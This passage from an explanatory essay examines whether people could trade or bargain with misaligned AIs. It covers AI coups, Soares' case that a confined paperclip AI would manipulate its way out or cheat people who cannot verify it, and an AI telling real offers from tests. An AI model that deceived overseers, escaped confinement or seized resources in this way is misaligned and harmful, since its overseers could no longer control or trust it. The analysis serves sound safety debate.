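On this view, AIs would own property and sell their work in a legal system they shared with people. People would hold much of the capital at the start and could live on the income. A very capable AI could gain wealth by working, so it would have less reason to risk a coup, which might fail or be discovered while it was recruiting allies. Newer AIs would one day make existing AIs obsolete too, so existing AIs might respect the property of people whose skills had become obsolete, to avoid setting a precedent for seizing it.

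How much protection this gives depends on how much AIs could expect to gain from a coup. A risk-neutral AI that expected to earn 20 per cent of everything lawfully would not attempt a coup with a 10 per cent chance of success. But if AIs already owned 99 per cent and were certain to succeed, the last 1 per cent would be safe only if taking it would destroy more than it was worth. As in the lopsided war, the stronger side would concede very little. Trade therefore protects people best while they are still strong enough to make a coup risky.

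The argument about obsolescence has weaknesses too. An AI that can upgrade itself, or pass its goal to a successor, need not expect to grow old as people do. Other AIs could also adopt a rule that protects old AIs but not people.

Even in the optimistic version, AIs may need to absorb some human culture and be inclined to seek compromise and avoid violence. One reply suggested that AIs that would never kill anyone could safely trade with people, even if the two sides disagreed about almost everything else. That is much less than a complete match of values, but developers would still have to achieve it.

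### Why an AI might not repay people who can't read it

People might have one valuable thing to offer an AI, which is its freedom. Suppose they have confined an AI that wants only paperclips, and they offer to release it if it later gives them half the universe. The AI prefers half the universe to staying confined, so both sides seem to gain. But Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people should not expect to receive their half.

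His first objection is that the AI would probably manipulate or hack its way out. He also considers an AI that couldn't. Once people released it, it could take everything, so it would give up half only if their decision to release it depended on its later choice.

Some decision theories recommend keeping a bargain even after the other side has done its part, if the other side acted only because it correctly predicted that the agent would keep it. Some people therefore hope that an AI following one of these theories would leave humanity a few galaxies. Soares replies that such an agent would keep the bargain only if an agent that was going to break it would have got a worse deal, so the theories do not make it generous.

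In his example, people examine the AI's code without fully understanding it. They guess there is a 50 per cent chance it will hand over half the universe. That gives them 25 per cent of the universe on average, which looks better than what they could expect from the next AI, so they release it. But they would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to cheat.

| | People can tell which kind of AI it is | People can only guess |
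|---|---|---|
| AI that will pay | Goes free and keeps half | Goes free and keeps half |
| AI that will cheat | Stays confined and gets nothing | Goes free and keeps everything |

In the right-hand column, cheating doubles the number of paperclips and has no drawback. An AI that understands the situation will therefore always cheat people who are guessing, so their 50 per cent guess is wrong.

It might seem enough for people to predict correctly, more often than not, whether an AI would keep a deal to give them half the universe. Suppose they had a 90 per cent chance of releasing an AI that was going to keep the deal, and a 40 per cent chance of releasing one that was going to cheat. An AI that had to choose between always keeping the deal and always cheating would expect 45 per cent of the universe from keeping it and 40 per cent from cheating, so it would keep it. If people asked for only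 1 per cent of the universe, even a very slight ability to tell the difference could be enough.

But the AI can do better than either by waiting until after its release, then studying what people checked, perhaps by scanning their brains, to work out whether they could have caught it. It can then keep the deal if their inspection really worked and cheat if it didn't. Asking for less doesn't solve the problem. Soares discusses a request for a single star system, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe. To cheat even then, the AI would have to put the chance that people hadn't missed the relevant facts below about one in 10²⁴, which is roughly the chance that 80 fair coin tosses all land heads. He thinks a superintelligence could probably become that confident if people had missed them.

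The AI could also cheat people without ruining its reputation. Soares imagines the AI hiding a password in an obscure part of its mind. Another superintelligence could prove that it understood the AI by finding the password, and the AI would then deal with it honestly. People would not find the password, so the AI would cheat them.

Even if people could tell that the AI would keep a promise to share, they would need to know what fraction it was offering and bargain accordingly. A rival AI might ask for less in return for its help, and might be better at checking whether the first AI would keep its promise. People would also have to describe what they wanted done with their share. Soares points out that even "diamond" is hard to define precisely enough for a mind that doesn't think in English, and a good future is much harder to define.

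He concludes that people who could check all this would hardly need the bargain, because they could probably use the same understanding to build an AI that shared their values. They could keep the paperclip AI switched off unless it produced the code for another AI. They would run the new AI only if they could see that it would spend 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what people value.

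These two abilities may not go together. In principle, recognising that one particular AI will keep one particular promise could be easier than building a good AI from scratch. Soares says he is unsure whether people could do the first without the second, but he would bet against it. His argument is also about people acting without help from an AI they can trust. Elara-3 would not have to guess about its rivals in the same way, and it would not need to trust them once Consensus-1 was enforcing the deal.

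### Could people promise AIs a share?

People could also reverse the order of the exchange by promising an AI a share of future resources if it helps them now, for example by revealing its real goals or helping to check a more powerful successor. The AI would then have to trust people to keep the promise after they had its help. This is the same commitment problem that arises whenever one party gets what it wanted first.

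An AI would have reason to doubt such a promise. Its developers control most of what it sees, so it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. The person making the offer might not have the authority to bind a company or a government, or might have lost power by the time the promise came due. Soares expects that a bureaucracy worried about competitors would decide whether to release an AI, and a similar institution might have to decide whether to keep a promise to one. Later generations might also see no point in turning a galaxy into paperclips for a machine their ancestors had switched off.

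Whether the AI accepts depends on what it would give up. Suppose it is risk-neutral and has a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, which it would lose by revealing its goals. If people promise it 20 per cent of all resources and it thinks they are 60 per cent likely to keep the promise, the offer is worth 12 per cent of all resources to it, so it should accept. It should refuse a promise of 1 per cent even if it is certain that people will keep it.

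If the AI's chance of taking over were only 0.1 per cent, it should accept the promise of 1 per cent even if it thought people only 20 per cent likely to keep it. People can therefore give up the least in deals with AIs that are still weak. An AI that would be satisfied with a small amount of resources would be even easier to persuade.

People could make their promises more believable by keeping smaller ones first and letting AIs see the record. They could put money in the hands of trustees legally required to pay, or pass laws that let AIs own property and sue. These measures help only if the AI can confirm that they exist and expects the institutions to last. None of them would bind a future government determined to change the law.

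Another suggestion is that people who ended up with a well-behaved superintelligence could run many simulations of the paperclip AI and reward it for being kind to the simulated people. The real AI might then be kind as well, in case it was in one of the simulations. Soares replies that the AI gets 1 universe of paperclips if it keeps everything, but only 0.51 if it gives people half and they later reward it with 1 per cent. The AI would give up less if people asked for a smaller share, but he also expects it to know when it is in the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run.

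People with a trustworthy superintelligence of their own could make a much stronger promise. In the 2026 scenario, the White House in effect gives up three-quarters of space. The misaligned AIs don't have to trust the White House, because they helped design the machine that enforces the agreement. *AI 2027* argues that once developers can reliably make a superintelligence follow a written specification, they can make one follow a treaty. Before then, they would have trouble building either an AI to represent people or one to guarantee people's promises.
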